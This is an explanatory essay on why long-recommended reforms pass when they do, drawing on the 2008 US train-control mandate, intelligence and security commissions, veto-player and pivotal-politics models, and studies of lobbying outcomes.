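# How Long-Recommended Reforms Become Law: Policy Windows, Focusing Events and Opposition

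## Reforms that are recommended for years before they pass

A long-recommended reform is a specific legal change that several official inquiries, expert bodies or studies have proposed before any legislature enacts it. Such a proposal can wait for decades, even with its costs worked out and respected supporters, and then become law within weeks. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, asked the federal railway regulator to study whether to require automatic train control, equipment that brakes a train when its driver misses a signal. The mandate for a modern version became law on 16 October 2008, 34 days after a head-on collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

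The technology did not improve in those 34 days, so the explanation must lie in how legislatures take up proposals. Describing that process requires a few terms.

### From recommendation to law

A commission is a temporary panel that a president, government or legislature appoints to study a problem and propose remedies. It cannot pass laws. Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, attributes a commission's influence to its independence, the standing of its members and, in the United States, its inclusion of both parties.

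Some governments set up an inquiry after each disaster to work out what went wrong. The NTSB is a permanent body that determines the probable cause of accidents and issues safety recommendations, according to its *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015). Its recommendations are not binding. After a collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, killed eight commuter passengers, the NTSB asked the regulator in 1997 to require train control on all track that commuter and intercity passenger trains use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the regulator replied that the equipment was expensive and that the solution was more affordable technology.

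A bill is a draft law that a member of the legislature has formally introduced. In Congress only a member can do this, so a recommendation cannot become a bill without a sponsor. A bill stays pending until it passes or the two-year Congress ends, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Federal Legislative History*. If it expires, a sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it. Nineteen Congresses ended without acting on the first train-control recommendation before the twentieth did.

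Introducing a bill is much easier than getting it onto the agenda, the short list of issues that lawmakers are seriously considering at a given time. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) that each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, and its chair picks the few that go further. The committee may hold a hearing, at which agencies, companies and other interested parties testify. The most important step is the markup, a meeting at which committee members vote on amendments and then on sending the bill to the full chamber. Chairs rarely call a markup unless they expect to win the vote.

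Leaders of the majority party largely decide which bills reach the House floor. The House considers most of them under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. For most of the rest, the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, sets terms of debate for each bill, which then needs only a simple majority to pass.

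The Senate works differently because no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Sixteen senators have to sign a motion for "cloture", and the chamber votes on it two session days later. It usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to limit further consideration to 30 hours. The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but any senator can block this by objecting.

Both chambers must agree on identical text, either by sending amendments back and forth or by appointing a conference committee to write a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and it seldom does.

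After a reform is signed into law, agencies write detailed rules and those bound by the law have to comply. This can take longer than the legislation did. The 2008 rail law set a deadline of the end of 2015, which Congress then moved to the end of 2018, with up to two further years for some railroads. The NTSB (2021) announced that the railroads had met the final deadline of 31 December 2020. Dating the reform by working equipment rather than by signature therefore places it twelve years later.

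### Where the government controls the timetable

In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, the cabinet normally commands a majority in the lower house and controls most of its time. Standing Order 14 of the House of Commons gives government business priority on every sitting day, with a few exceptions. Lilly's *Who should control the parliamentary timetable?*, an analysis from the Brexit disputes, lists the main exceptions in each session as 13 Fridays for bills from individual members, 20 days for opposition parties and 35 days for debates that backbenchers choose. The government still picks the dates of the opposition and backbench days. According to Lilly, about 5% of individual members' bills became law in the decade before her analysis.

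Ministers can also limit debate on their own bills. A "programme motion", which passes by simple majority, sets the time for each stage in the Commons. The House of Lords has no equivalent, according to the Institute for Government's *How can the government timetable legislation in Parliament?*. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, describes the Commons rules as a way to stop individual members and minorities from blocking what the governing party wants.

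The two systems therefore delay reforms in different ways. A British proposal rarely lacks time in the Commons if the cabinet backs it, but has little chance of advancing otherwise. For example, a parliamentary committee proposed that a cross-party House Business Committee should draft the Commons' weekly agenda. The Commons endorsed the idea in 2010, and the coalition government promised to carry it out but dropped it in 2013.

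An American proposal has to get past more people than one in Westminster, but it can start without the executive. The rail safety bill came from the chair of a House committee. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (September 2008) that the administration had left train control out of its own proposal and objected to an "arbitrary" deadline for it. A transport minister in Westminster with those views could probably have kept the mandate off the parliamentary timetable.

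### Three questions about one law

Accounts of a reform's success often merge three questions: why it reached the agenda, why it passed when it did, and why the law took the form it did. A crisis can explain the timing without explaining the other two. The rail law is a good example because it is easy to summarise as "a crash led to a mandate".

Train control was on the congressional agenda well before the Chatsworth collision. The legal authorization for the regulator's safety programmes had expired in 1998, so the committees had a standing reason to write a rail safety bill. Several serious accidents in 2004 and 2005, including a chlorine release in South Carolina that killed nine people, added to it. The House passed its version by 377 votes to 38 in October 2007. The Senate passed a different one by unanimous consent on 1 August 2008, six weeks before the collision.

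The two chambers still had to agree on a single text. The House approved a combined version twelve days after the crash, and the Senate accepted it by 74 votes to 24, according to ProPublica. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Chatsworth "expedited the legislative process". That careful claim is probably right, but even the timing has other possible explanations. That Congress was in its last months, and the bill would have lapsed if it hadn't passed before the end. The combined text also authorized about $13 billion for Amtrak and other passenger rail, which had its own supporters.

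The crash had even less influence on the form of the law. The House had wanted the largest railroads to install train control by the end of 2014. The Senate had wanted it by the end of 2018, and only from railroads whose safety performance the transport secretary judged inadequate. The final deadline, the end of 2015, fell between the two. The law also covers busy freight lines that carry gases poisonous to inhale, a provision that fits the chlorine accident far better than a commuter collision. Chatsworth may explain why the enacted law covers commuter and intercity passenger operators as well as the big freight companies. The House mandate, as congressional researchers summarised it, applied only to the big companies. This explanation is an inference from comparing the versions and can't be tested.

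In January 2001 a US commission on national security warned of a direct attack on American soil, and the press and the new administration mostly ignored it. According to Tama, after the attacks of 11 September Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. In this case, the attacks explain both how the idea reached the agenda and when it passed, while the design came from the commission's earlier report.

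### Why enacted reforms mislead

Political scientists have three main models for explaining how long-recommended reforms pass. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) describes John Kingdon's window model, in which major change needs attention to a problem, an existing solution and a motive to choose it, all during the same brief opportunity. Event models treat sudden harm as the main cause of change, because it draws attention to a neglected risk and strengthens the people who had warned about it. The advocacy coalition framework covers longer periods and explains change by the rivalry between alliances, each made up of officials, groups and experts who share beliefs about policy.

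All three explanations fit the rail law, but that does little to show which is right. Most laws were preceded by an alarming event within a few years, drew on an earlier proposal and had an alliance pushing for them, so a researcher who works backwards from a law will usually find all of these.

This is the selection problem, and it can mislead badly. Suppose that experts have recommended 100 reforms for years, and that during some period a relevant crisis occurred for 80 of them but not for the other 20.

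| | Passed | Did not pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met a crisis | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Met no crisis | 2 | 18 | 10% |

In this example a crisis makes no difference, since one reform in ten passes with or without it. Yet a historian who studies only the ten enacted reforms finds a crisis behind eight of them and concludes that crises drive reform. Testing that conclusion means comparing how often reforms pass after a crisis with how often they pass without one, which requires the 90 failures. With other numbers in the right-hand columns, the effect of a crisis could be very large, and the ten enacted cases would look the same.

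A fair test therefore needs recommended reforms that failed, events that produced no law, and laws that passed without an event. The NTSB, for example, counted 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that train control could have prevented, but histories of the 2008 mandate tend to focus on one or two of them. After riots devastated Detroit in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission, whose report sold more than two million copies but, in Tama's judgement, produced no significant change in policy. By contrast, a commission under Alan Greenspan helped the Reagan White House and congressional Democrats compromise on Social Security when the pension programme faced a financing shortfall in 1982. That shortfall was a foreseeable deadline rather than a sudden event, although Tama treats it as a crisis.

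The Social Security case also suggests that researchers have to decide what counts as an event before they look at the outcome. If they count any kind of pressure, they will find a crisis behind every law.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined 85 countries, whether or not reform had followed a disaster. Most earlier research on policy after natural disasters, according to the paper, covered only one case or a handful. For each country, the study measured the number of floods, storms, earthquakes and similar events in 2007–2011, along with the deaths, people affected and economic losses, against that country's own long-run average. It compared these measures with the change by 2011–2015 in the government's scores for disaster policy, on a scale from 1 to 5 across 22 activities. The correlation between disaster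 exposure and policy change was very weak and slightly negative. About three-quarters of the countries reported better policy, so anyone who picked a disaster-struck country and looked for later improvement would usually have found it, even if the disaster had not caused it.

Governments scored themselves, and an average of 22 activities could easily miss one important statute, so the study cannot establish how the Chatsworth crash affected the rail bill. It is stronger evidence that even a severe disaster does not bring reform by itself. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses from disasters that were several times their 30-year averages, Japan's partly from the 2011 tsunami. Japan then reported no policy improvement, while Chile reported the second-largest of all 85 countries.

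## What commissions add and how often they are followed

Governments keep appointing commissions even though commissions have no power over them. Congress alone has created more than 170 since 1989, including some only to plan anniversaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2025). One reason is to get ideas, since a panel of specialists can study a problem for longer and in more depth than legislators can. Another is to find terms that both parties can accept.

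Commissions also offer political cover. Tama recounts how in 1983 President Ronald Reagan used a panel led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to win congressional backing for the bitterly contested MX nuclear missile.

A leader may create a commission simply to put off a decision. Herbert Hoover wrote in his memoirs that as president he had created commissions chiefly to keep gadflies occupied. When California's governor vetoed a bill on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024, he announced an expert group on the subject.

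### How a report helps a bill

Tama found that other officials or experts had usually already proposed what commissions recommended. In his account, a commission mainly adds credibility, because legislators learn from a joint report that a proposal is both sound and safe to support. More than two-thirds of the panels he studied reported unanimously. A commission that investigates a disaster can also establish an agreed account of what happened, so that debate can move on to remedies.

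The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to rethink American cyber defence, both recommended reforms and drafted bills to enact them. It published 82 recommendations in March 2020, and its staff turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of draft legislation, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute.

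Four members of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission were sitting members of Congress. Senator Angus King served on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Representative Jim Langevin chaired a subcommittee of its House counterpart. Those committees write the annual defence authorisation, a bill that lawmakers cannot easily let fail. Nine months after the commission's report, the authorisation for 2021 included 22 of its provisions. Luck also helped, because the pandemic had disrupted ordinary lobbying. The commission's director recalled that his draft text was readily available to people looking for material to put in the bill.

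Sitting members of Congress can also be a handicap. Twelve of the 18 people on the 2010 commission on the federal deficit served in Congress, and only 11 of the 18 approved its final proposals. Tama thinks President Barack Obama would have done better to appoint respected former members. The subject probably explains the difference, because few members of Congress had fixed views on cybersecurity, whereas the deficit plan combined spending cuts with tax increases, which the parties had fought over for decades.

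### Tama's count of national security commissions

Individual successes and failures are weak evidence of what usually happens to a commission's advice, so Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, examined all 51 US national security commissions that reported from the start of the Reagan administration in 1981 through 2006. To qualify, a panel had to include at least one private citizen and have a deadline of no more than four years for its final report. Tama left out the commissions on closing military bases because the president and Congress must accept or reject their lists without changes.

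He measured influence in two ways. First, he checked whether the government had fully, partly or not at all adopted the recommendations each report stressed most within two years. Second, he asked commissioners, their staff and the responsible officials to rate each panel's effect on policy from one to five. He conducted 209 interviews. The median score was 2.95, and the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, scored highest, at 4.61.

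The ratings are the weaker measure. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), which reviews the book and includes Tama's reply, Loch Johnson noted that as few as two people had rated some panels, with a median of six. A 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although by Tama's own account the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored lower, at 2.78, although Johnson, who had worked for it, credits it with several quiet improvements inside the agencies.

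Tama mainly compares "crisis" commissions, which governments create in response to a disaster or scandal, with "agenda" commissions, which they create to advance a policy goal when there has been no such event. *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff 2019) reports adoption rates for an enlarged set of 55 commissions, running to 2009.

| Key recommendations | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
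|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis commissions | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Agenda commissions | 31% | 17% | 52% |

FDD, citing the original 51 commissions, puts the figures at about half and 31%, so the gap exists even without the commissions added later. Tama also found that commissions appointed by the executive, which start work sooner, and those with narrow mandates had more influence, but the 9/11 Commission fit neither description.

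### Did the commissions cause the reforms?

A disaster makes lawmakers want change and also leads them to appoint a commission, so the 25-percentage-point gap between the two types does not show how much the commissions themselves contributed. The table would look the same if the pressure for change alone had raised full adoption from 31% to 56%.

Governments also choose which crises to investigate. In the United Kingdom, media attention and the wish to avoid blame strongly influence whether ministers appoint an inquiry. Investigated crises may therefore differ from others in how much pressure for reform they generate.

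Tama's statistical tests control for other characteristics of the commissions, but every case in his data has a commission. Isolating the effect of having one would require a comparison with similar crises that had none. Such cases exist, as when Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded counterterrorism powers, about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks without waiting for a commission.

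Tama's case studies come closer to an answer. President George W. Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission in 2004, mainly to relieve political pressure after American inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Its 74 proposals included combining the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism divisions and creating a national security division in the Justice Department. According to Tama's interviews, the White House had not considered changes on this scale before, and the FBI's director opposed the merger within his bureau. Bush endorsed both proposals, and both new bodies existed within a year.

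A senior FBI official who acknowledged the bureau's opposition told Tama that the reorganisation had happened because of the commission. This is better evidence than a commissioner's recollection, since the official had no obvious reason to give the commission undue credit. The scandal made some change likely, and the commission seems to have determined what that change was.

It can be hard to tell crisis commissions from agenda commissions. According to MeriTalk, a technology news outlet, a Solarium staff member said the panel had started as a non-crisis commission and become more of a crisis one as cyberattacks increased. Tama classifies commissions by why they were created, which prevents a researcher from moving the successful ones into the crisis group afterwards.

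### Why other counts give different answers

*Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) reports a much lower rate. Zegart traced 340 recommendations for reforming US intelligence from 12 unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001. Before the September 11 attacks, the government had successfully implemented 35 of them (about 10%) and taken no action on 268 (79%). Most of the 35 only called for more study, according to *9/11* (Zegart, 2007), a blog post about the book.

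Zegart and Tama disagree less than these numbers suggest. She counted every recommendation on intelligence, while he counted only those a commission had stressed. He also required only that a recommendation be adopted, because a commission has usually disbanded before agencies carry out its advice, whereas she required implementation. Her 12 studies included think-tank reports and the FBI's own strategic plan, which lacked the standing of a bipartisan panel.

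The period also matters, because Zegart's count stops just before the September 11 attacks, which gave several of the ideas a second chance. The Hart-Rudman Commission's plan, which led to the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks, came out in January 2001, only about eight months before the count ended.

The Solarium figures show how much a commission's implementation rate can change depending only on when it is measured. According to FDD, Congress and the executive had implemented 22% of the 82 recommendations in less than a year, 58% at least in part within two years, and about three-quarters after five years. FDD is not a neutral judge, because it houses the project that continues the commission's work and scores its progress.

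Some studies count commissions rather than individual recommendations. Tama reports that Thomas Wolanin examined 99 commissions in a 1975 book and found that the government had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. On this measure, a commission with ten main proposals counts as a success if the government acts on one, so the rate is a poor guide to any single proposal's chances.

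There is no reliable overall figure for how often the recommendations of British public inquiries are followed, because no one has consistently tracked what happened to them. The Institute for Government found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990. A minister's acceptance of a recommendation is easy to record, but it may take years to tell whether practice has changed.

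The Law Commission of England and Wales, a permanent body that reviews areas of law that may need reform, does much better. By its own count, governments have implemented about two-thirds of its reports in whole or in part since 1965. Much of its work concerns technical subjects, such as trusts or land registration, that rarely divide the parties. It often attaches a draft bill to its report, and the House of Lords has a special procedure for its uncontroversial bills. Since 2010, ministers have also had to confirm that they seriously intend to reform an area of law before the commission takes on a project there, which screens out many proposals that a government would never adopt.

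How often recommendations are followed also depends on who has to act. Bush could carry out much of the Robb-Silberman report on his own authority, and the White House pressed reluctant agencies to comply. Opponents in Congress have more chances to stop or weaken a proposal that needs a statute.

### A single head for US intelligence

The Defense Department was the main opponent of a proposal to put one official in charge of US intelligence. From 1947 the director of central intelligence ran the CIA and was also responsible for coordinating the other agencies, but the Pentagon controlled most of the money. In 1955 a commission under former president Hoover recommended that the director hand over the daily running of the CIA and concentrate on intelligence as a whole. Glenn Hastedt, another contributor to the exchange in Holsti and colleagues, traces the idea of a separate director of national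 intelligence back to at least a 1971 report by James Schlesinger. Later reviews repeatedly cited the need for more central authority.

Hart-Rudman's main contribution was to homeland security. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined a briefing on its recommendations, but a congressional aide later told Tama that the Department of Homeland Security would not exist without the commission. But the law that created the department left the director of central intelligence in place, with the same limited control over other agencies.

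The September 11 attacks alone did not bring about a single intelligence chief, and neither did the first major inquiry into them. In December 2002 a joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees issued recommendations that assigned duties to a "Director of National Intelligence", a post that did not yet exist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2004). Erik Dahl writes that some members dissented harshly and that the proposals attracted little public support.

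The 9/11 Commission's report, published on 22 July 2004, proposed the same post. The commission's vice-chair, Lee Hamilton, had publicly backed the idea before the commission started work. This time the ten members, five from each party, were unanimous. Slade Gorton, a Republican member, said that he and others had chosen not to write minority opinions that would weaken the report. The commissioners then lobbied for their proposals, and some continued with private money after the commission formally closed.

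Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed the changes at first. Tama credits strong public support with overcoming their opposition. Comparing the two inquiries gives some support to his view that it mattered who recommended the changes, since both responded to the same attacks and favoured the same post.

However, the timing had also changed, with the commission reporting less than 15 weeks before a presidential election. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, quickly endorsed its recommendations, and Bush backed a national intelligence director on 2 August. Both chambers passed bills in early October but could not agree on a common text before the election. Afterwards, objections from the chair of the House Armed Services Committee and his allies stalled a compromise. The bill would lapse when the Congress ended in early January, which set a second deadline.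 Both chambers passed a final version in December, and Bush signed it on the 17th.

The Defense Department and its allies won substantial concessions in return. They had argued that a strong civilian chief might give military operations a lower priority. According to Johnson, Congress responded by stripping the new director of meaningful authority over budgets and personnel. The Pentagon kept its large intelligence agencies, and a clause in the law protected the existing legal responsibilities of department heads. Tama accepts that the director was weaker than the commission had wanted but thinks the office has still improved cooperation among the agencies.

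The new post counts as at least partial adoption of the recommendation under Tama's standard, but a researcher who asked whether one official now controlled US intelligence would probably record a failure.

### Does repetition help?

Half a century of reports had made the idea of a stronger intelligence chief familiar, which was useful in 2004. Dahl points to disaster research suggesting that crises lead to reform most readily when the solution is already under discussion. Lawmakers who want to act within weeks have little time to invent an institution, but if an earlier panel has worked out the details or drafted a bill, they can start from that.

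But a long series of recommendations can also be a sign of strong opposition, since a proposal that nobody resists should pass after one or two reports. Suppose that 50 proposals are easy, with a 50% chance of passing after each report, and 50 are contested, with a 5% chance. About 28% of the proposals pass after the first report. Of those left, about 21% pass after the second, and then about 15% after the third. Each proposal's chance of passing stays the same from one report to the next, and the overall rate falls only because the easy proposals pass sooner, leaving a larger share of contested ones.

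A low success rate among often-repeated proposals does not show that repetition is useless. In Zegart's count, 84% of the recommendations concerned the same four problems, including poor information sharing and weak human intelligence. These may have been the most important problems, the ones whose solutions threatened the most powerful agencies, or quite possibly both.

Repetition does not prove that the advice is right, either. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, a critique of an article by Zegart, disputes her assumption that new threats called for reorganisation and argues that the agencies had given accurate strategic warning of terrorism. Panels also read their predecessors' reports and sometimes share members or witnesses, so matching conclusions from several panels are not independent findings.

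In the intelligence case, repeated recommendations seem to have kept a design available without weakening the opposition to it. The Defense Department's objections still shaped the 2004 law, decades after the first proposals. The Solarium commissioners, by contrast, worked in a field that one participant called an "unusual blank page", and some of their proposals became law within a year.

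## Veto points and scarce agenda time

In the 1999–2000 Congress, the House of Representatives voted 276 to 136 to let doctors bargain collectively with health insurers, which antitrust law prevented. No senator would sponsor a matching bill, and the proposal went no further. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) report in *Lobbying and Policy Change* that insurers and business groups strongly opposed it. Senate Democrats also reportedly did not want to give the bill's author, Tom Campbell, a success to campaign on, because he was running against one of them, Dianne Feinstein.

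A reform can fail without losing a vote because it must get through every veto point, meaning any stage at which a person or body can stop a bill, while opponents need to block it at only one. Suppose a bill faces six veto points: a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, agreement on a common text, and the president's signature. If it has an 80% chance at each and the stages are independent, its overall chance is about 26%. In practice, the stages affect one another. For example, a committee chair who expects the other chamber to ignore a bill has less reason to spend time on it.

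### Limited time and committee control

Congressional leaders can push only a few bills at once. In *One Obstacle among Many*, Curry and Lee (2022) listed the majority party's priorities in each two-year Congress from 1985 to 2020, using leaders' opening speeches and the bill slots that each chamber reserves for its leader. The lists ran from 11 to 24 items and averaged about 16. A commission's proposal that is not on the list has to compete for the remaining time.

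The Senate's procedure for ending debate can take several days even when a bill is sure to get 60 votes, so the majority leader has to decide whether a modest reform is worth the time.

An industry lobbyist wanted faster tax write-offs for companies' computers. The lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues that the proposal had no real opponents, but that the only tax bills getting serious attention were on the estate tax and the "marriage penalty". A congressional supporter of extending some energy tax credits had a similar problem. Nobody objected to the credits, but their supporters struggled to find a tax bill to add them to. Reformers look for must-pass bills partly because they can solve this problem.

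Committees add to the difficulty because each has jurisdiction over certain subjects. A proposal that covers several subjects, as many AI bills do, may need help from committees that are competing for control of it. Curry and Lee note that party leaders now often bypass committees, but leaders presumably do so mostly for bills they care about.

Opponents have little reason to speak up while a bill is stalled. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, fighting a proposal draws attention to it, so people who prefer the existing policy often wait until the proposal starts to advance. A reform that has been endorsed for years without visible opposition may still have many opponents.

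### Tsebelis's veto players

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A collective actor, such as a legislative chamber, agrees by majority vote. Veto players can be institutional, such as a president or a chamber, or partisan, such as the parties in a coalition government.

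In his later book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players increases or their views move further apart. For example, suppose rules are scored from 1 (laxest) to 100 (strictest). The House, the Senate and the president must all agree to any change, and their preferred rules are at 40, 50 and 60. If the current law is at 45, the House will reject anything stricter and the other two will reject anything laxer. No law between 40 and 60 can be changed, for the same reason.

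Adding a fourth veto player at 55 makes no difference, because the existing three already block every change it would block. Adding one at 75 extends the stuck range to 40–75. How hard a reform will be therefore depends on the veto players' positions as well as their number.

A British government with a single-party majority is close to being the only veto player. The United States has more veto players, which makes a reform harder to pass but also harder to repeal.

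### Krehbiel's pivotal politics

Tsebelis's theory treats a whole chamber as one actor. Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics*, focuses on the pivot, the individual legislator whose vote decides whether a bill becomes law. He argues that the pivot is usually the member whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one who completes a simple majority. A filibuster uses Senate debate rules to block a bill that has majority support but fewer than 60 votes.

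A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) sets out the model in four steps. The median legislator, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, proposes a bill or accepts the current law. The filibuster pivot then decides whether the bill can proceed. If it proceeds, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

In a simple example, 100 senators each hold a different position from 1 to 100, with higher numbers meaning they want a stricter rule. Each votes for whichever option is nearer their position. A stricter bill needs 60 votes, so its supporters must include everyone from 41 to 100, and the senator at 41 is the pivot.

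If the current law is at 45, no stricter bill can pass, even though 55 senators want one, because the pivot already finds the law too strict. If the law is at 30, it is 11 points too lax for the pivot, who will accept a bill that is up to 11 points too strict, which puts the limit at 52. The median senator, between 50 and 51, can therefore get almost exactly the rule he or she wants.

If an event makes every senator want a rule 10 points stricter, the pivot moves to 51, and a law at 45 can move as far as 57.

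A president who opposes stricter rules makes reform much harder, because supporters then need 67 Senate votes to override a veto. With the original positions, the pivot is the senator at 34. A law at 30 can move only to 38, far short of what the median senator wants. The example leaves out the House, where an override also needs a two-thirds majority.

| Situation | Votes for a stricter law | Pivot | Limit if law is at 45 | Limit if law is at 30 |
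|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions | 60 | 41 | No change | 52 |
| After the event | 60 | 51 | 57 | 72 |
| President opposed | 67 | 34 | No change | 38 |
| President opposed, after the event | 67 | 44 | No change | 58 |

The last row shows that a crisis may change many minds without producing a law. The same event that would allow a substantial reform under a willing president would leave a law at 45 unchanged under a hostile one, even though every senator had changed position by the same amount.

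Elections can also change who holds the pivotal vote. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how business groups spent years seeking limits on class-action lawsuits. The groups first replaced a proposed cap on damages with a plan to move many cases to federal court, and won over some Democrats. President Bill Clinton and enough Senate Democrats to block the bill still opposed it. It passed only after George W. Bush had replaced Clinton and Republicans had gained Senate seats.

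### What the model leaves out

In Krehbiel's model the median legislator can always make a proposal, so a law at 30 should change almost at once. In practice it may stay there for years because the leaders who control the schedule don't get round to it. An accident can therefore also lead to reform without changing anyone's mind. If the pivot would already accept a stricter law, the accident only has to make leaders find time for it.

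The example also treats each subject separately, but legislators trade across subjects. With the current law at 45, a bill at 50 would have 53 supporters, seven short of the 60 it needs. Its sponsors might win over seven opponents with concessions on an unrelated subject.

Party leaders have no special role in the model either. In the early 2000s the Republican Speaker of the House, Dennis Hastert, said he would not bring up a bill that most Republicans opposed, however many Democrats supported it. Suppose a Senate leader applied that rule in the original example, with a majority party made up of the 53 senators who want the laxest rules. A bill to move the law from 30 to 50 would have at least 60 votes, but only 13 or 14 of them would come from the majority party, so the leader would not schedule it.

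Finally, the senators in the example know exactly what each bill will do. A real legislator who wants a somewhat stricter rule may still vote against a bill that proposes one, fearing that the rule will turn out much stricter or more expensive than the bill's sponsors expect.

Political scientists disagree about how well the model fits actual lawmaking. For example, the filibuster pivot explains little about the period before the 1970s, when Senate practices were different. The model is more useful for showing why a majority may not be enough to pass a law than for predicting when Congress will act.

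### What happened to 98 lobbying issues

Baumgartner and colleagues avoided much of the selection problem by choosing issues without regard to how they would end. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to those that lobbied more, and asked an in-house lobbyist at each one which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about the resulting 98 issues, and followed each issue for about four years.

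| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No policy change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

After four years, existing policy remained unchanged on 59% of the issues. On 62 issues, lobbying had begun before the initial two-year period and continued after it. Farm groups, for instance, sought freer trade with Cuba in successive Congresses without coming close to getting it.

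When policy did change, the change was significant about twice as often as it was modest. Baumgartner and colleagues think this is because lawmakers' attention is so scarce that those who take up an issue see little point in small adjustments. Another possible explanation, from Krehbiel's model, is that the laws most open to change are those furthest from what the pivot wants. The categories may also exaggerate the pattern, because the researchers judged significance partly by whether advocates got most of what they asked for.

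Policy changed on 41% of the issues, but this figure is not an estimate of a commission proposal's chances. The sample favours subjects that many organisations lobby on and probably undercounts disputes that involve only courts or agencies. The 41% also includes changes the executive made without a new law.

#### Attention and opposition

About a third of the sides seeking change complained of a lack of attention or support, compared with 17% of the sides defending existing policy. About a quarter of those seeking change reported no active opposition. Baumgartner and colleagues regard an absence of opposition as a good predictor of failure, but in their statistical model, neither opposition from organised interests nor complaints about inattention reliably predicted whether a side seeking change would succeed.

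The evidence on press and government attention is similarly uncertain. After four years, policy had changed on 21 of the 64 issues that received low or moderate attention (33%) and on 19 of the 34 that received more (56%). The researchers' test across all four levels of attention could not rule out chance as the explanation. A reform's prospects may also affect how much attention it gets, because reporters and officials have more reason to watch a proposal that seems likely to pass.

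#### Money and the White House

Money was a poor predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got the outcome it wanted on 52% of the 64 issues where the comparison was possible, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. For individual organisations, the correlation between spending and success was close to zero.

A broader measure of resources, which included staff, members and assets as well as spending, did have some effect. Baumgartner and colleagues compared sides at the 80th percentile of resource advantage over their opponents with sides at the 20th. Better-resourced defenders of existing policy had an estimated 94% chance of fully keeping it for two years, compared with 76% for the others. For those seeking change, the estimated chance of at least partial success was 32% compared with 17%. After four years the effect was weaker for defenders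 and had disappeared for those seeking change.

One side had a very large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. When that side sought change, policy changed on five of 12 issues, about the same rate as in the whole sample. When it defended existing policy, policy changed on one of seven. These are very few cases, but they fit the idea that resources are more useful for blocking a reform than for passing one.

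Wealth may still have considerable influence on policy despite these findings. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy reflects past lobbying, so a wealthy group may only need to keep what it has. Wealthy groups also often face wealthy opponents, or work alongside poorer allies who win or lose with them. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) notes that another major study, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, reached a different conclusion about political influence, and attributes such disagreements to how researchers measure it.

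The president's position predicted policy change much better than money did. The administration pushed for change on 12 issues, and significant change followed within four years on eight of them. It defended existing policy on 18 issues, and significant change followed on only three. One of those three was a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, on which a new president reversed his predecessor's position.

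Part of this difference may arise because presidents pick fights they expect to win. Presidents can also change some policies without Congress. After Congress dropped a provision on cheaper AIDS drugs for Africa from a trade bill, Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

### When the majority's own priorities fail

Reforms that party leaders make a priority get attention, but many still fail. Curry and Lee tracked 284 majority-party priorities between 1985 and 2020. When one party controlled both chambers and the presidency, it failed to enact anything on 43% of its priorities. The figure was 51% under divided government, but the difference could be due to chance.

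Unified control had more effect on how much the majority achieved. The majority got most of what it wanted on 35% of its priorities under unified government, compared with 15% under divided government. Partial successes were more common under divided government (34% versus 22%), perhaps because each party had something to bargain with.

The majority party clearly succeeded without support from members of the minority party and its top leaders on only ten of 254 priorities (4%) in an earlier version of Curry and Lee's data, according to the University of Maryland's *Majority party rules maybe not*. A long-recommended reform with supporters in both parties therefore has an advantage that many party priorities lack, but it may have no leader willing to spend time on it.

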